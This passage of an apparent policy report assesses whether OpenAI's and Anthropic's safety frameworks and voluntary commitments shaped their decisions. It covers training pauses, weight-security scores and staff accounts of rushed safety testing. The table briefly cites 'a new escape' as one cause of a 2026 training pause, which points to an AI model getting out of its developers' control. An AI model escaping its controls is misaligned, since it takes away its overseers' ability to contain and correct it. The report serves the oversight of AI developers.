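| OpenAI's High designation for biology, July 2025 | Yes | Moderate, with no known delay | Anthropic's example | Fairly strong |
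| Late or missing safety reports, 2025 | Little; other promises did | None; it saved time | Pressure to launch | Against voluntary promises |
| OpenAI's first training pause, July 2026 | No | High | Attack on Hugging Face | Weak |
| OpenAI's restrictions on Astra, August 2026 | Yes | Probably high | The same attack; federal review | Strong |
| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | Partly, through a safety case | High | A new escape; publicity | Moderate |
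| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | No | Six weeks or more | The chief executive's judgment; lobbying | Weak |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November 2026 | No | Low | The same | Weak |

The frameworks worked best when they named a specific capability and the company already knew how to build the safeguards. They had less influence on the most expensive decisions. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused or postponed major training work, an incident or an executive's judgment was usually the more direct cause.

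Part of the reason may be that a framework's effects are hardest to see when it works best. If a company starts building classifiers a year early because its policy will require them, there will be no pause to report. These nine cases are the visible ones, so they probably undercount this kind of preparation, which Karnofsky says was the main purpose.

### Studies of kept promises

The most systematic evidence concerns an older set of commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the Biden administration had obtained from 2023 onwards. They wrote a detailed rubric for each commitment and looked for public evidence that the company had met it.

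OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This is worrying because security is central to most safety frameworks, and a company cannot rely on its other safeguards if it cannot protect its weights.

But a zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Companies have more reason to keep quiet about security than about any other area. The study therefore measures disclosure more reliably than conduct, and its main recommendation was that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form others can verify.

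The study also can't isolate the effect of a framework, because large companies with big safety teams are more likely both to write one and to keep their other promises. The same problem affects the link between framework grades and testing grades in the AI Safety Index. Only twelve companies have published frameworks, and several revise them every few months, so no statistical method is likely to separate these causes.

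A more promising approach is to compare risks within one company, as the comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol did with models. Anthropic has thresholds for biological weapons but none for cyberattacks, while OpenAI has both. If thresholds matter, Anthropic's biological safeguards should be ahead of its cyber safeguards by a wider margin than at OpenAI. An outside assessor with access to both companies could check this and find out when work on each safeguard began. Internal plans from before a threshold took effect would be better evidence than anything the companies have written since.

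### What current and former staff report

Karnofsky's account of how ASL-3 motivated staff and ASL-4 discouraged them is the most detailed testimony from inside a company. He was arguing for a looser policy, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how well the strict one had worked at ASL-3, but he did have a reason to stress its failure at ASL-4.

OpenAI's chief executive has also linked the company's conduct to its earlier promises. According to the Inquirer, Altman said in August that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities got ahead of safety and alignment. Executives can cite a public promise when they defend a delay to staff and investors. But his statement doesn't show that the promise caused the delay, which he had already attributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

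Fortune quotes a commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who welcomed the pauses but added, "Next time let's do it proactively". If-then commitments are meant to prompt action before harm occurs, and this looks like an insider's admission that the company acted only afterward.

Earlier accounts from OpenAI are harsher. Jan Leike, who co-led its Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Two months later, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. One employee told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

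GPT-4o was one of the first major models OpenAI released after publishing its Preparedness Framework, so this is a direct report of how the framework worked under pressure. OpenAI ran the tests, which it might not have done in that form without the framework, but the launch date determined how long they took. With Astra in 2026, OpenAI restricted its work as soon as the early results came in. The framework may have gained influence over those two years, or the danger may have become too obvious to ignore.

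The "Pacing the Frontier" letter gives the broadest view of what staff believe. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories and stresses that they asked for tools to slow development later, without calling for a slowdown now. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. Their companies already had frameworks that were supposed to set out when to hold back, but both men still asked the government to help build a way to make every developer do so.
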